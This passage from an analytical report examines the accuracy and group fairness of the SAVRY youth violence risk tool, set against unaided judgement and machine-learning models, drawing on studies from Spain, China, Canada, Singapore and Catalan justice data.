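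Individual studies vary around these averages. *The Predictive Validity of the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth* (Ortega-Campos, García-García and Zaldívar-Basurto, 2017) covers all 594 minors against whom the juvenile court in Almería, Spain, opened a case in one year. Within two years, 35.5% of them faced a new case, and the AUC was about 0.74. *Predicting Reoffending Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)* (Zhou, Witt and colleagues, 2017) covers 246 boys in a youth detention centre in Hunan, China, whom two psychiatrists interviewed and rated. Five years later, police had rearrested 63 of them for violence, and the AUC for the total score was 0.68.

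The gap between the Almería and Hunan results may partly reflect risk factors particular to China that SAVRY misses, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but the samples also differ in a way that would produce such a gap in any country. The Almería group included everyone charged, however minor the offence, and its average SAVRY total was 8.6. In Hunan the average was 19.1. Daniel, with 17, would be close to average in Hunan or Singapore and twice the average in Almería. Two-thirds of the Hunan boys already had a high rating for history of violence, so this item could hardly distinguish between them, and it did not predict further violence. Ranking people by risk is easier in a mixed group than in a uniformly troubled one. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the Spanish study counted any new case.

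A tool with an AUC of 0.7 still misclassifies many people. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports a 2012 analysis by Fazel and colleagues of 73 samples, covering both algorithmic and structured professional judgement tools for violence risk. Among people the tools rated high risk, 41% went on to offend violently, while 91% of those rated low risk did not.

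### The summary rating against the total

The Spanish study does not show whether the assessor's final judgement predicts better than a plain sum of the items, because neither figure it reports measures that judgement. It gives 0.748 for the "summary risk rating" and 0.737 for the "risk total score". The summary risk rating is almost certainly the plain SAVRY total, since it runs from 0 to 36 and its average of 8.59 matches, within rounding, the sum of the averages for the three groups of risk factors (3.51, 2.12 and 2.97). The risk total score is probably a total that takes the protective factors into account.

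The best evidence comes from Chevalier's (2017) dissertation, *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, which collected 69 samples with 10,871 people, covering SAVRY and similar tools for adults and children. The average AUC was 0.70 for both total scores and summary ratings. The two differed significantly in only eight samples, and summary ratings had the higher AUC in five of them.

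The evidence looks less favourable to judgement when SAVRY is considered alone. The summary rating did better than the total score in four of Chevalier's 15 SAVRY samples, equally well in three and worse in eight. One of the eight is a study by Hilterman and colleagues (2014) of young people on probation in Catalonia, which found 0.75 for the total and 0.68 for the rating. Three of the four samples that favoured the rating come from Lodewijks and colleagues in the Netherlands, and Lodewijks later wrote a handbook chapter on SAVRY with the tool's creators. In the other 11 samples, the simple average is 0.68 for the total and 0.63 for the rating.

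Even so, the comparison is a little unfair to the assessors, because a summary rating has only three levels and the total has 49. Coarse categories lose information whoever assigns them. In the Singapore table, a third of all pairs of one violent reoffender and one other boy have the same rating, and each such pair counts as half in the AUC. The YLS/CMI's risk bands follow from its total by fixed cut-offs, and nobody in the Singapore study adjusted them, so grouping the scores was enough to lower its AUC for violence from 0.69 to 0.59. SAVRY's AUC fell by only 0.02 from the total to the assessors' three levels, so the assessors probably made up for some of the lost information.

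A better test is whether, among people with the same total score, those with a higher summary rating are more likely to reoffend. Chevalier was able to run this test on 23 samples. A one-step increase in the rating, from low to moderate or from moderate to high, was associated with almost double the odds of the outcome (odds ratio 1.96). This is the strongest evidence in favour of the assessor's discretion. In the four samples that used SAVRY, the odds ratios ranged from 1.15 to 2.16 and none was statistically significant alone, so for SAVRY the effect is plausible but not established.

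The result also does not show where the extra accuracy comes from. Assessors may know things that the items leave out, such as whether Daniel's uncle is reliable, or they may weigh the items better than a total that counts each one equally. In Hunan, only four items predicted violence independently of the others: non-violent offending, negative attitudes, risk-taking and anger. An assessor who gave these more weight than a history of self-harm, for example, would predict violence better than the total score without knowing anything beyond the form. A formula could do the same, which is why the comparison with machine learning in Catalonia matters. Guy's figures give some support to the weighting explanation. Across all structured professional judgement tools, raters who used only files reached an AUC of 0.68, and those who also held interviews reached 0.70, a difference that could be due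 to chance. If much of the assessors' advantage came from meeting the person, that gap should be larger.

### Structure against unaided judgement

Until recently, the evidence that structured tools predict better than a professional's unaided opinion was weaker than its reputation, although most experts treat the matter as settled. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine earlier reviews, all of which favoured structured tools. None of the nine had compared tools and unaided judgement directly. They relied on 46 studies of unaided judgement, of which two-thirds dated from the 1980s or before and 89% had a high risk of bias. Many of these studies treated a decision to release someone as a prediction that the person was safe instead of measuring forecasts, although, as the first section explained, officials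 decide cases for other reasons too.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, found 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools were significantly more accurate at predicting violent, sexual and general reoffending. This result held across different populations and settings, and after the researchers accounted for study quality.

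In these comparisons, the tools' total scores were more accurate than unaided judgement. In practice, a SAVRY assessor gives a summary rating, so the finding applies to SAVRY as a list of well-chosen items and only indirectly to SAVRY as its manual describes it. Summary ratings and total scores are equally accurate on average across such tools, so the summary rating is very likely more accurate than unaided judgement too, but nobody has established by how much.

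### Ethnicity and sex

Equal treatment of groups can mean three things here. Equal accuracy means that the ratings rank people equally well within each group, which researchers test by comparing AUCs. Equal ratings means that the groups have the same average score. Error-rate balance means that the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates.

A tool can rank people accurately within a group and still overstate that group's risk. If assessors gave every girl three points too many, the AUC for girls would not change, because their order would stay the same, but more girls who never reoffend would appear dangerous. Most group comparisons of SAVRY report AUCs, and an AUC within one group cannot detect this kind of bias.

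The figures below are for the SAVRY total and violent reoffending. Chu and colleagues collected them from earlier studies.

| Sample | Follow-up | AUC by group |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 year | Indigenous 0.64, white 0.65 |
| Canada, same young people | 3 years | Indigenous 0.84, white 0.70 |
| Canada, same young people | 3 years | Girls 0.80, boys 0.78 |
| Canada, second sample | 2 years | Girls 0.72, boys 0.69 |
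| Canada, third sample | 10.4 years | Girls 0.57, boys 0.78 |
| Australia | 6 to 18 months | Indigenous 0.76, English-speaking background 0.68, other backgrounds 0.47 |

SAVRY ranked Indigenous youths about as well as, or better than, white or English-speaking youths in these samples, but the groups are small. For Indigenous Canadians, Jung and Thomas give a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.83 at one year and 0.69 to 0.98 at three years. The results for girls are good over two or three years and poor over ten. The lowest AUC is for Australians whose families came from other language and cultural backgrounds. The total score did no better than chance for them (0.47), although the AUC for the whole sample was 0.66. Chu and colleagues suggest that the items may not fit these young people's experiences.

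*Are risk assessments racially biased* (Perrault, Vincent and Guy, UMass Medical School, 2017) examined how SAVRY and the YLS/CMI perform for Black and white Americans when probation officers complete them in ordinary work. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that such tools predict reoffending equally well across racial groups. *The structured assessment of violence risk in youth demonstrates measurement invariance* (Cohn, Perrault and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAVRY's items relate to the underlying risk in the same way for Black and white youths, and found that they do, so a given set of ratings means the same thing in both groups. This is reassuring about the items taken together, but the test does not involve reoffending, so it cannot show whether errors fall equally on both groups.

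Average SAVRY scores differ between ethnic groups. Palo Alto University's *How May Colonialism Factor into Indigenous Youth Risk for Violence* reports that Indigenous youths in Canada get higher risk scores. It describes SAVRY as reasonable to use with them, but calls for assessors to take account of culture and for research into why the scores are higher, including the role of colonialism. Palo Alto University's *SAVRY Predictive Validity in Asian Youth* reports on a study of 573 young people rated by Canadian probation officers, 445 of them white, in which Asian Canadians scored significantly lower than white Canadians. Unequal averages do not prove bias, because the groups may go on to offend at different rates, but they make equal error rates unlikely.

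Evidence on SAVRY's error rates is scarce. Jung and Thomas note that SAVRY produces more false positives among girls than among boys, even in samples where its AUC for girls is high. They do not give the rates or the denominator. If they mean the share of high-rated girls who did not reoffend, a lower base rate of reoffending among girls could explain the difference. The most detailed error rates by ethnicity come from the Catalan data that researchers later used to test machine learning.

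### Agreement between raters

Two assessors who read the same file should reach similar ratings. Researchers measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

| Source of figures | SAVRY total | Summary rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and Thomas | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Catalonia (cited by Ortega-Campos and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
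| Singapore (Chu and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.88 |

In two of the three comparisons, raters agreed less on the overall judgement than on the total score, as one would expect, because the total is a sum of items with written rules. The Singapore raters agreed more on the judgement, perhaps because they shared a sense of which cases were serious, or perhaps by chance, since they rated at most 30 files twice.

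Raters agreed least on the social and contextual items, such as peer rejection, parental management and community disorganisation. Agreement on these items was 0.42 in Singapore and 0.60 in Catalonia, compared with 0.69 and 0.89 for the historical items. An assessor can count past offences in a file but has to form an opinion about a family. If assumptions about ethnicity or class affect the ratings, they have the most scope to do so on these items.

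### Research raters, interested authors and doubtful items

Published figures probably overstate SAVRY's accuracy when agencies use it. Chevalier compared studies in which agency staff did the ratings in their regular work with studies in which researchers arranged them. For structured professional judgement tools overall, the AUC of the total score was 0.65 in the field and 0.71 in research. She suggests that research raters tend to have more training. The AUC varied even more by country, from 0.59 in eight US samples to 0.78 in nine Dutch ones, and she could not fully explain this. A US court that cites the international average of 0.7 may therefore overestimate the accuracy of its own assessors.

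Reviewers disagree about whether a tool's creators report better results than other researchers. Guy and Chevalier found no such effect. In Guy's analysis, the average AUC was 0.67 when a study's authors included the tool's creators, 0.71 when they included its official translators and 0.68 when they included neither. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), as summarised by Palo Alto University, concluded that studies by a tool's creators reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies, and that none of the 25 studies with a creator among the authors disclosed the interest. The doubling cannot refer to AUCs, which have a maximum of 1, and the analysis also covered actuarial tools, so the findings may not conflict as much as they seem to. Chevalier's test also treated only a tool's creators as having an interest, so it would not have counted a researcher who later became their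 collaborator, as Lodewijks did.

Some SAVRY items may also act as proxies for ethnicity or poverty. Community disorganisation is the clearest case, because it describes a young person's neighbourhood rather than anything the person has done. It does have some predictive value. In Almería, assessors rated it moderate or high for 31% of reoffenders and 16% of non-reoffenders. In Hunan, a rating one level higher was associated with double the odds of violent reoffending. But it was not among the four items that remained predictive after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the others, so leaving it out might reduce accuracy only slightly.

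*Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* points out that unequal rates of imprisonment can themselves raise Black people's scores on actuarial tools. Removing one item from SAVRY would not solve this problem, because several items, including past supervision failures and parental criminality, draw on the same kind of record. Since arrests affect both the ratings and the recorded outcome, heavier policing of one district can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. In principle, a SAVRY assessor can allow for this in the summary rating, since no formula requires them to count a parent's conviction, but doing so would lower an AUC based on arrests.

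## SAVRY and machine learning tested on the same young people

Comparing the accuracy and group fairness of SAVRY and machine learning requires results from both methods for the same people, and few studies have them. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui searched for research linking machine learning to structured assessments of young offenders and found five studies, most with marginal gains in accuracy. The main evidence comparing SAVRY with machine learning comes from Catalonia. Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) compared assessors' ratings with machine-learning models in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*. In *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) then looked for the causes of the differences and concluded that the models were somewhat more accurate than SAVRY but less fair.

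Assessors influence this comparison by rating the items, which are used in the SAVRY total and in some of the models, and by judging the overall risk. Neither paper examines what courts did with the ratings.

### The young people

The data come from CEJFE, the research centre of the Catalan justice department. CEJFE's *La reincidència en la justícia de menors* (2017) covers 4,753 young people who finished a court measure, a mediation or another intervention in 2010, and follows them to the end of 2015, for five and a half years on average. All had offended between the ages of 12 and 17. Juvenile justice staff had assessed 855 of them with SAVRY as part of their ordinary work, towards the end of the sentences, so the ratings could not have influenced the sentences. Every sentence in the sample had ended, so the problem of selective labels does not arise. A table by Miron and colleagues implies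 that only about 19% of the 855 were in custody, although they describe the young people as incarcerated. The others were on probation.

Staff tended to use SAVRY on young people who seemed more likely to be violent, so the 855 are not a random sample. Their average SAVRY total was 15.7, which makes Daniel, with 17, a fairly typical member of the group. The researchers counted a new arrest as reoffending, and 321 of the 855 (38%) reoffended. The base rates differed a good deal between groups:

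| Group | People | Reoffended | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish nationals | 524 | 168 | 32% |
| Foreign nationals | 331 | 153 | 46% |
| Latin American | 155 | 69 | 45% |
| Maghrebi (north-west African) | 127 | 70 | 55% |
| Boys | 747 | 299 | 40% |
| Girls | 108 | 22 | 20% |

### How the comparison worked

The researchers trained models on three sets of inputs. The demographic set included sex, nationality, region of origin, province, age at the time of the offence, earlier offences, the type of offence, and the kind and timing of the sentence. The SAVRY set included the 24 risk items, the six protective factors, subtotals and the assessor's summary rating, so models trained on it used the assessor's overall judgement as an input. It also included whether the young person was in custody or on probation, which is a court's decision and not part of SAVRY. The third set combined the other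 two.

The researchers tested seven standard algorithms in each paper, including logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network, using cross-validation. They divided the 855 people into ten parts, trained on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every person had a prediction from a model trained without their data. In each round, they set aside a tenth of the training data to choose among 30 random settings of each algorithm. They repeated the whole procedure with different random splits, 50 times in the 2019 paper and 20 times in the later one.

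The researchers turned a model's predicted probability into a high or low label by choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders labelled high and the share of non-reoffenders labelled low. They set a cut-off for the SAVRY total in the same way. For the summary rating, they counted only "high" as a prediction of reoffending and both "moderate" and "low" as predictions of no reoffending, a choice that greatly affects the results.

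The researchers measured fairness using disparity ratios for false positive and false negative rates, with boys or Spanish nationals as the reference group. The 2019 paper adds a ratio for the share of each group labelled high risk. The researchers treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, but note that this range comes from US law and has no legal standing in Catalonia.

### Which method predicted better

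| Method | AUC, 2019 paper | AUC, 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| SAVRY total | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Summary rating | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Best model, SAVRY inputs | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Best model, demographics and criminal history | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Best model, all inputs | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The best models ranked people better than the assessors did, by 0.05 to 0.07. With 855 people, sampling error alone is about 0.04 in either direction for each figure, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. Almost all of it came from the demographic and criminal history inputs. Models that had only the SAVRY set did little or no better than the assessor's rating, and their result differed by 0.03 between the two papers, although the young people were the same. Logistic regression did about as well as the neural network and slightly better than the random forest, so more complicated algorithms brought no clear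 benefit.

The total's 0.64 is close to the average that Chevalier found when agency staff did the ratings. The summary rating did slightly better than the total here despite having only three levels. Hilterman's earlier study of young people on probation in Catalonia found the reverse. Tolan and colleagues publish only the rating's average and standard deviation for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, but on a three-level scale those figures fix the counts:

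| Summary rating | People | Reoffended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 326 | 74 | 23% |
| Moderate | 382 | 154 | 40% |
| High | 147 | 93 | 63% |

The AUC calculated from these counts matches the published value of 0.66. The assessors sorted people into groups with clearly different reoffending rates, although a quarter of those rated low risk were rearrested.

The 2019 paper also provides some evidence that the assessor's final judgement adds predictive information beyond the items. In a logistic regression on the SAVRY inputs, the summary rating was the only input with a statistically significant effect. With the other inputs held constant, young people rated high were 37 percentage points more likely to reoffend than those rated low. The difference was still 29 points after demographics and criminal history were added to the model. The individual items look useless in this regression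 partly because the inputs also include totals of those items, so the regression cannot separate their effects. This problem does not affect the result for the rating. That result agrees with Chevalier's finding that people with the same total are more likely to reoffend if the assessor rated them higher, and for SAVRY it is stronger evidence than anything in her four samples.

The comparison favours the models in at least two ways. A SAVRY summary rating forecasts violence, but the outcome here was any new arrest. An assessor who rates a persistent shoplifter as low risk for violence may be right, yet the rating counts as a mistake if he is arrested for stealing again. The models, by contrast, were trained on the same outcome used to score them. It is hard to judge how much this affected the comparison. In pooled studies the SAVRY total predicts offending of all kinds nearly as well as violence,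 so the effect may be small. But Catalan youths whose main offence was violent were no more likely to reoffend than the others (61% of both reoffenders and non-reoffenders had a violent main offence), which suggests that violence and general reoffending were rather different in this sample.

The models could also use information that would be useless for other cohorts. The year of the main offence was among the strongest predictors in the logistic regression. All the sentences ended in 2010, so the year mostly reflects how long the case had taken, and it would not help a court assessing a boy in 2026. Cross-validation within one cohort cannot reveal this problem, because the sentences in every part of the data ended in the same year. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found that only 8% of the studies it covered had tested a model on outside data, and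 that 82% had a high risk of bias.

### Who was wrongly labelled

The disparities behind the 2019 paper's title concern foreign nationals. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models labelled foreigners high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. They were also more likely to miss Spanish reoffenders than foreign ones. The SAVRY total and the summary rating both stayed within the 0.8 to 1.2 band for foreigners as a whole.

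Among the foreigners, the total and the summary rating were again close to parity for Latin Americans but not for Maghrebi youths. The 2019 paper places the Maghrebi total outside the band on every measure, while Miron and colleagues describe it as close to the limit. The ratio of the Maghrebi false positive rate to the Spanish one was higher for the summary rating than for the total. Models with the demographic inputs gave less equal results than SAVRY for both groups, and Maghrebi youths fared worst.

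The ratio between the sexes for the SAVRY total was within the band. Assessors were a little less likely to rate a non-reoffending girl high than a non-reoffending boy (a ratio just under 0.8). Logistic regression using demographics and criminal history was three to four times as likely to mislabel boys as it was to mislabel girls.

The choice of inputs explains most of this. Models trained on the SAVRY set alone were only slightly more unequal by origin than the SAVRY total, and they stayed within the band for Latin Americans but not for Maghrebi youths. The large disparities appeared when the researchers added demographics and criminal history. Including the SAVRY items as well reduced the gaps in many cases, though not to the level of the total.

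Foreigners and Spaniards had similar average totals, 16.3 and 15.3 out of 48. Foreigners had higher ratings for previous violence, delinquent friends, low empathy and disrupted care in childhood, while Spaniards had higher ratings for anger problems, attention deficit and criminal parents. The total counts every item equally, so these differences largely cancel out.

A trained model gives items different weights, and this one also used nationality as an input. In the 2019 logistic regression on all inputs, being Maghrebi raised the predicted chance of reoffending by 15 percentage points and being Latin American raised it by 13 or 14, with everything else held equal. Being a girl lowered it by 20 points. Two boys with the same record and SAVRY ratings would therefore get quite different scores if one was Spanish and the other Moroccan.

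Miron and colleagues checked the models with LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple linear model around it. When logistic regression was given all the inputs, the ten most important were all demographic facts or facts about the offence, earlier record and sentence, with foreign nationality and sex at the top. They object that a young person can't change any of these, and that a justice system which relies on them coerces people instead of helping them to change. This objection doesn't depend on any measure of error, and it also applies to much of Daniel's points formula, although that formula ignores where he was born.

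### Did the assessors do worse than the total?

Comparing the SAVRY total with the summary rating helps show whether discretion widens group gaps, because both start from the same items and differ only in the assessor's judgement. Miron and colleagues report that assessors were more "lenient" than the total, with fewer false positives and more false negatives. The summary ratings also showed larger disparities than the total for Maghrebi youths and between the sexes.

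The assessors' leniency depends heavily on the researchers' cut-off. Counting only a high rating as a prediction of reoffending gives a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 71%. If moderate ratings count as well, the rates become 53% and 23%, and the assessors no longer look lenient. The researchers say that they chose the stricter cut-off to maximise balanced accuracy, but the counts above give a balanced accuracy of 59% with the strict cut-off and 62% with the looser one. A high rating also referred specifically to violence, so assessors had no reason to give it to everyone who might be arrested for any offence.

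A stricter cut-off also increases the ratio between the two groups' error rates. Suppose that Maghrebi non-reoffenders rank a fifth of a standard deviation higher than Spanish ones, both on the total and in the assessors' judgement of risk. A cut-off that mislabels 40% of the Spaniards will then mislabel 48% of the Maghrebis, a ratio of 1.2, while one that mislabels 10% of the Spaniards will mislabel 14% of the Maghrebis, a ratio of 1.4. The summary rating had the stricter cut-off, so it could easily show a larger disparity than the total even if the assessors had added no bias of their own.

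The sample also included only 57 Maghrebi youths who did not reoffend. With a false positive rate of around 10%, the assessors' result for this group depends on five or six wrongly rated people, or perhaps a few more. One extra mistake moves the ratio by nearly 0.2, about the distance from parity to the edge of the band. If assessors wrongly rated exactly 10% of Spanish non-reoffenders high, and were just as likely to make this mistake with a Maghrebi youth, their ratio would fall outside the band about two times in three by chance alone.

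The error bars in the published charts reflect only the variation between runs with different random splits, so they show how much a model's results depend on chance in training. They do not show how much the results would change with a different set of young people, which is the only uncertainty that matters for the total and the rating, because neither needs training.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, measured this second kind of uncertainty on the wider Catalan dataset. They trained a model on 4,652 cases without SAVRY items, reached an AUC above 0.7, and resampled the test cases to see how much each group's results could vary. They looked at 41 groups and excluded any with fewer than 100 people in the test data. Even so, they concluded that the uncertainty in small groups made it almost impossible to say whether the model was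 fair. The SAVRY sample has 108 girls and 127 Maghrebi youths, not far above that minimum.

Miron and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the sex difference. Assessors know SAVRY was designed mainly for boys, so they may read a girl's scores differently or rely more on their own opinion. If assessors did rate girls as lower risk, the adjustment was in the right direction, because girls in the sample reoffended half as often as boys. The total score had more equal error rates for girls and boys, but only because it gave girls high scores more often than their later conduct justified.

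### Two attempts at correction

Miron and colleagues tried two ways of changing the training data. They present both as tests of where the disparity came from and say they do not recommend either as a remedy.

One method the researchers used equalises base rates by adding cases to the training data until the groups have the same reoffending rate. Lowering the foreigners' rate from 46% to the Spanish 32%, for example, would require adding about 146 non-reoffending foreigners to the 331 in the sample. The added cases are drawn from the non-reoffenders already there, so the model sees some of them more than once. For girls, the method instead requires about 35 more reoffenders, all drawn from the same 22 girls.

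This lowered AUC by about 0.01 on average. In most cases it also brought the ratios for sex and foreign nationality inside the band, so the difference in base rates must have caused a good part of the disparity. The effect was weak for models trained on the SAVRY set, which had less disparity to remove.

The other method, learned fair representations, comes from a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues. It rewrites each person's data to hide which group they belong to while preserving as much other information as possible. Miron and colleagues applied it to the inputs that included sex and nationality. It reduced disparity about as much as equalising base rates did, but lowered AUC by around 0.06. The corrected models relied on SAVRY items such as family dynamics, positive attitudes and antisocial behaviour instead of nationality and sex. Their AUC was about 0.65, no better than the assessors'.

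Both corrections had side effects:

- They narrowed the gap between Spaniards and foreigners partly by making more mistakes about Spaniards. With the combined inputs, learned fair representations raised the false positive rate for Spaniards without lowering it for foreigners, so more innocent people got a high-risk label and nobody gained.
- Some corrected models overshot and discriminated against girls, probably because so few girls were in the data.
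- Equalising base rates for foreigners as a whole left Maghrebi youths outside the band, while the neural network ended up favouring Latin Americans over Spaniards.
- After equalisation, sex or nationality remained at or near the top of the list of important inputs. The model still used the fact, but had learned something different from it.

Even with these drawbacks, the first correction complicates the paper's general conclusion. Models with equalised base rates kept an AUC of about 0.71, against 0.66 for the summary rating, and generally brought the gap between foreigners and Spaniards within the band. On the paper's two measures, they were more accurate than the assessors and did about as well on the broad comparison by nationality. They did worse for Maghrebi youths, although the assessors' own figures for that group are uncertain. The finding that machine learning is less fair than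 SAVRY therefore applies to models without any fairness correction.

### Does machine learning lead to unfairness?

The 2019 abstract offers an explanation of why machine learning leads to unfairness "even when protected attributes are not used in training", but the evidence that this happens without those attributes is thin. Only the models trained on the SAVRY set excluded sex and nationality, and their disparities were modest. Neither paper reports a model trained on criminal history that leaves out sex, nationality and origin. The researchers argue that other inputs would carry the same information, which is often true. But without testing such a model, it is impossible to say how much of the disparity a developer could remove by leaving out those three attributes, and how much would remain because foreign and Spanish youths had different records.

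The SAVRY total's errors may also be more even across the two groups partly because it predicts less well, since a tool with no predictive power has perfectly balanced errors. If the models wrongly label 26% of non-reoffending Spaniards and 49% of non-reoffending foreigners, a ratio of 1.9, and have an AUC of 0.72, then replacing enough of their labels with coin tosses to reduce their advantage over chance to that of the SAVRY total would change the rates to 35% and 49%, a ratio of 1.4. Lower accuracy could therefore account for perhaps half of the difference in disparity between the models and the total. The rest arises because the total doesn't include nationality and because other items offset those on which foreigners scored higher.

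The most serious gap in the two papers is that neither reports how often a high-risk label proved right in each group, which is needed to judge predictive parity. Northpoint defended COMPAS on this measure. The researchers say they looked at eleven further measures and found them highly correlated, but predictive parity is unlikely to correlate with them because, by Chouldechova's equation, it conflicts with balanced error rates here.

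The equation gives a rough idea of the missing figures. The earlier example used these base rates and showed that equally reliable labels and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate for foreigners 1.8 times the Spanish one. The ratio would be 2.6 for Maghrebi youths and 0.38 for girls compared with boys. The models' actual ratio for foreigners was almost 2, but the expected ratio is also above 1.8 because the models caught a larger share of foreign reoffenders than of Spanish ones. A high-risk label from the models was therefore probably right about as often for foreigners as for Spaniards, or slightly more often. The three- or fourfold gap between boys and girls is also close to what the base rates would produce.

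The same reasoning applies to the SAVRY total. Its AUC of 0.64 is roughly what a tool achieves if its cut-off labels 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders high risk. If these rates are the same in every group, 56% of the foreigners labelled high risk will reoffend, but only 41% of the Spaniards. The figure is 50% for boys and 28% for girls. Such a tool has equal error rates across groups, but its high-risk label gives a judge a quite misleading picture of girls.

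Across the whole sample, the chance of reoffending rises by about 1.3 percentage points with each additional point on the total. The one-point difference between the average totals of foreigners and Spaniards therefore predicts a gap in reoffending of little more than 1 percentage point, but the actual gap was 14. At any given total, a foreign youth was considerably more likely to be rearrested than a Spanish one. Petersen and colleagues would count this against the total as a risk score. They argue that a fair score should correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group and rank people equally well within each, and that equal error rates are the wrong test for a score.

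Which standard is right depends on whether police arrest some minorities more readily, which the data cannot show. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen, and it would inflate those groups' base rates. If it explains the gap in Catalonia, the total, which barely distinguishes between foreigners and Spaniards, is closer to the truth than the arrest records. If police treated everyone alike, the total understated the foreigners' risk and the models described it correctly. The argument that a court should never raise a boy's risk score because he is Moroccan does not depend on how police behaved, because it concerns what justice requires and would hold even if the prediction were accurate.

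Much of this could be checked. CEJFE has published its research databases for reuse, according to EuroPris' *Access to Research Databases of the Department of Justice, Catalonia*, and Tolan and colleagues released their code and processed data. A researcher could calculate predictive parity for each group, train the models without sex and nationality, set the rating's cut-off at moderate, and resample the young people to get realistic margins of error. Testing the models on a later cohort would be harder but more valuable. CEJFE's series, which includes *La reincidencia en la justicia de menores* (2017), continued with a new study of juvenile reoffending in 2023, and models fitted to the 2010 group would have to predict those later cases without relying on dates.

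## Machine learning tested against other structured instruments

In Catalonia, machine learning models ranked young offenders by risk somewhat better than SAVRY did, but they wrongly labelled foreigners high risk more often than they did Spaniards. Studies of other tools partly support the finding about accuracy and contain little evidence about fairness. In nearly all of these studies, officials used their judgement to rate the items.

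### Five studies of young offenders

Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui looked for peer-reviewed studies published since 2016 that link machine learning to a structured instrument for young offenders. Their last search, in February 2026, produced 28 records from four databases, and five studies met their criteria.

| Place | Young people | Instrument | AUC of best model | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
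| Catalonia | 855 | SAVRY | 0.73 | SAVRY total, 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 5,942 | Ministry of Justice Case Assessment Tool | 0.75 | The tool's own score, 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Singapore | 3,744 | YLS/CMI 2.0 | 0.69 | Logistic regression, 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Washington State | 227,451 | Washington State Juvenile Court Assessment | 0.72 | Logistic regression, 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Florida | 11,472 | Prevention Assessment Tool | 0.74 | Logistic regression, 0.74 | 0.00 |

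The machine learning models all reach about the same accuracy, but their gains over the methods they were tested against vary widely, mostly because researchers chose different methods for comparison. In Japan and Catalonia, they used an instrument's own score, with its points fixed in advance. In the other three places, they used a logistic regression, which already takes its weights from local data.

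In an invented example, 400 boys are assessed on two yes-or-no items, an earlier finding of guilt and trouble at school, with 100 boys in each of the four combinations. Of the boys with neither problem, 20 reoffend, compared with 25 of those with only school trouble, 45 of those with only an earlier finding, and 50 of those with both. A score that gives one point per item has an AUC of 0.62, because it treats a boy with only school trouble like a boy with only an earlier finding. Logistic regression gives the earlier finding more weight and reaches 0.65. A random forest also reaches 0.65, since the regression already ranks the four groups correctly and no model can do better with these two items. The forest could do better than the regression only if the effect of one item depended on the other, for instance if school trouble raised the risk for boys with an earlier finding and lowered it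 for everyone else.

The large studies suggest that risk items rarely combine like that. In Washington, all model types came within about 0.01 of each other, and sample size mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The Japanese gain may therefore come mostly from better weights, but the review gives no regression result for Japan to test this. Singapore is the exception, and the review attributes the random forest's lead there to nonlinear relationships between risk factors. However, the forest also used administrative data, and the review does not say whether the regression did.

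Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui also write that machine learning is more likely to show a gain over unstructured judgement. None of the comparisons in their table involves unstructured judgement, so that claim needs other evidence.

Only the Catalan study measured fairness between groups, so readers of the review cannot tell whether the learned models for the other four tools widened or narrowed any gap. The review's search terms also did not include large language models, which could in principle read a case file and rate the items. The review therefore cannot show whether anyone has tried this, or how closely such ratings would match a trained assessor's.

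### A much higher figure from British police records

One recent British result is far above the review's five AUCs. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained on 346,685 conviction records from the Police National Computer. For reoffending within three years, the best models reached an AUC of 0.87 for any offence and 0.84 for violence. The study did not test a structured instrument on the same people, so it cannot show how much of this accuracy is due to machine learning. A national database covers people with very different criminal careers, and ranking is easier in a mixed group, as the SAVRY studies in Almería and Hunan suggested.

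Verrey and colleagues also report that, after correction, their models met five definitions of fairness at once, with demographic groups within one percentage point of each other on every measure. This is consistent with Chouldechova's equation. The share of a group labelled high risk equals *p*(1 − FNR)/PPV, where *p* is the base rate, so two groups with the same share labelled high risk, the same false negative rate and the same PPV must also have the same base rate. Either the groups in the test data reoffended almost equally often, or the correction made it look as if they had. The result does not show that a developer can satisfy every definition when base rates differ.

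### RisCanvi, a formula for adult prisoners

Catalonia's second test case is RisCanvi, an actuarial instrument that its prisons have used since 2009. About 800 psychologists, lawyers, criminologists, educators and social workers were using it in 2021, according to El País (2021). They interview the prisoner and rate the items, and a formula calculates the result. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, describes two versions. The screening version has 10 items and rates risk as low or high. A high result or a violent offence leads to the full version, which has 43 items and three risk levels.

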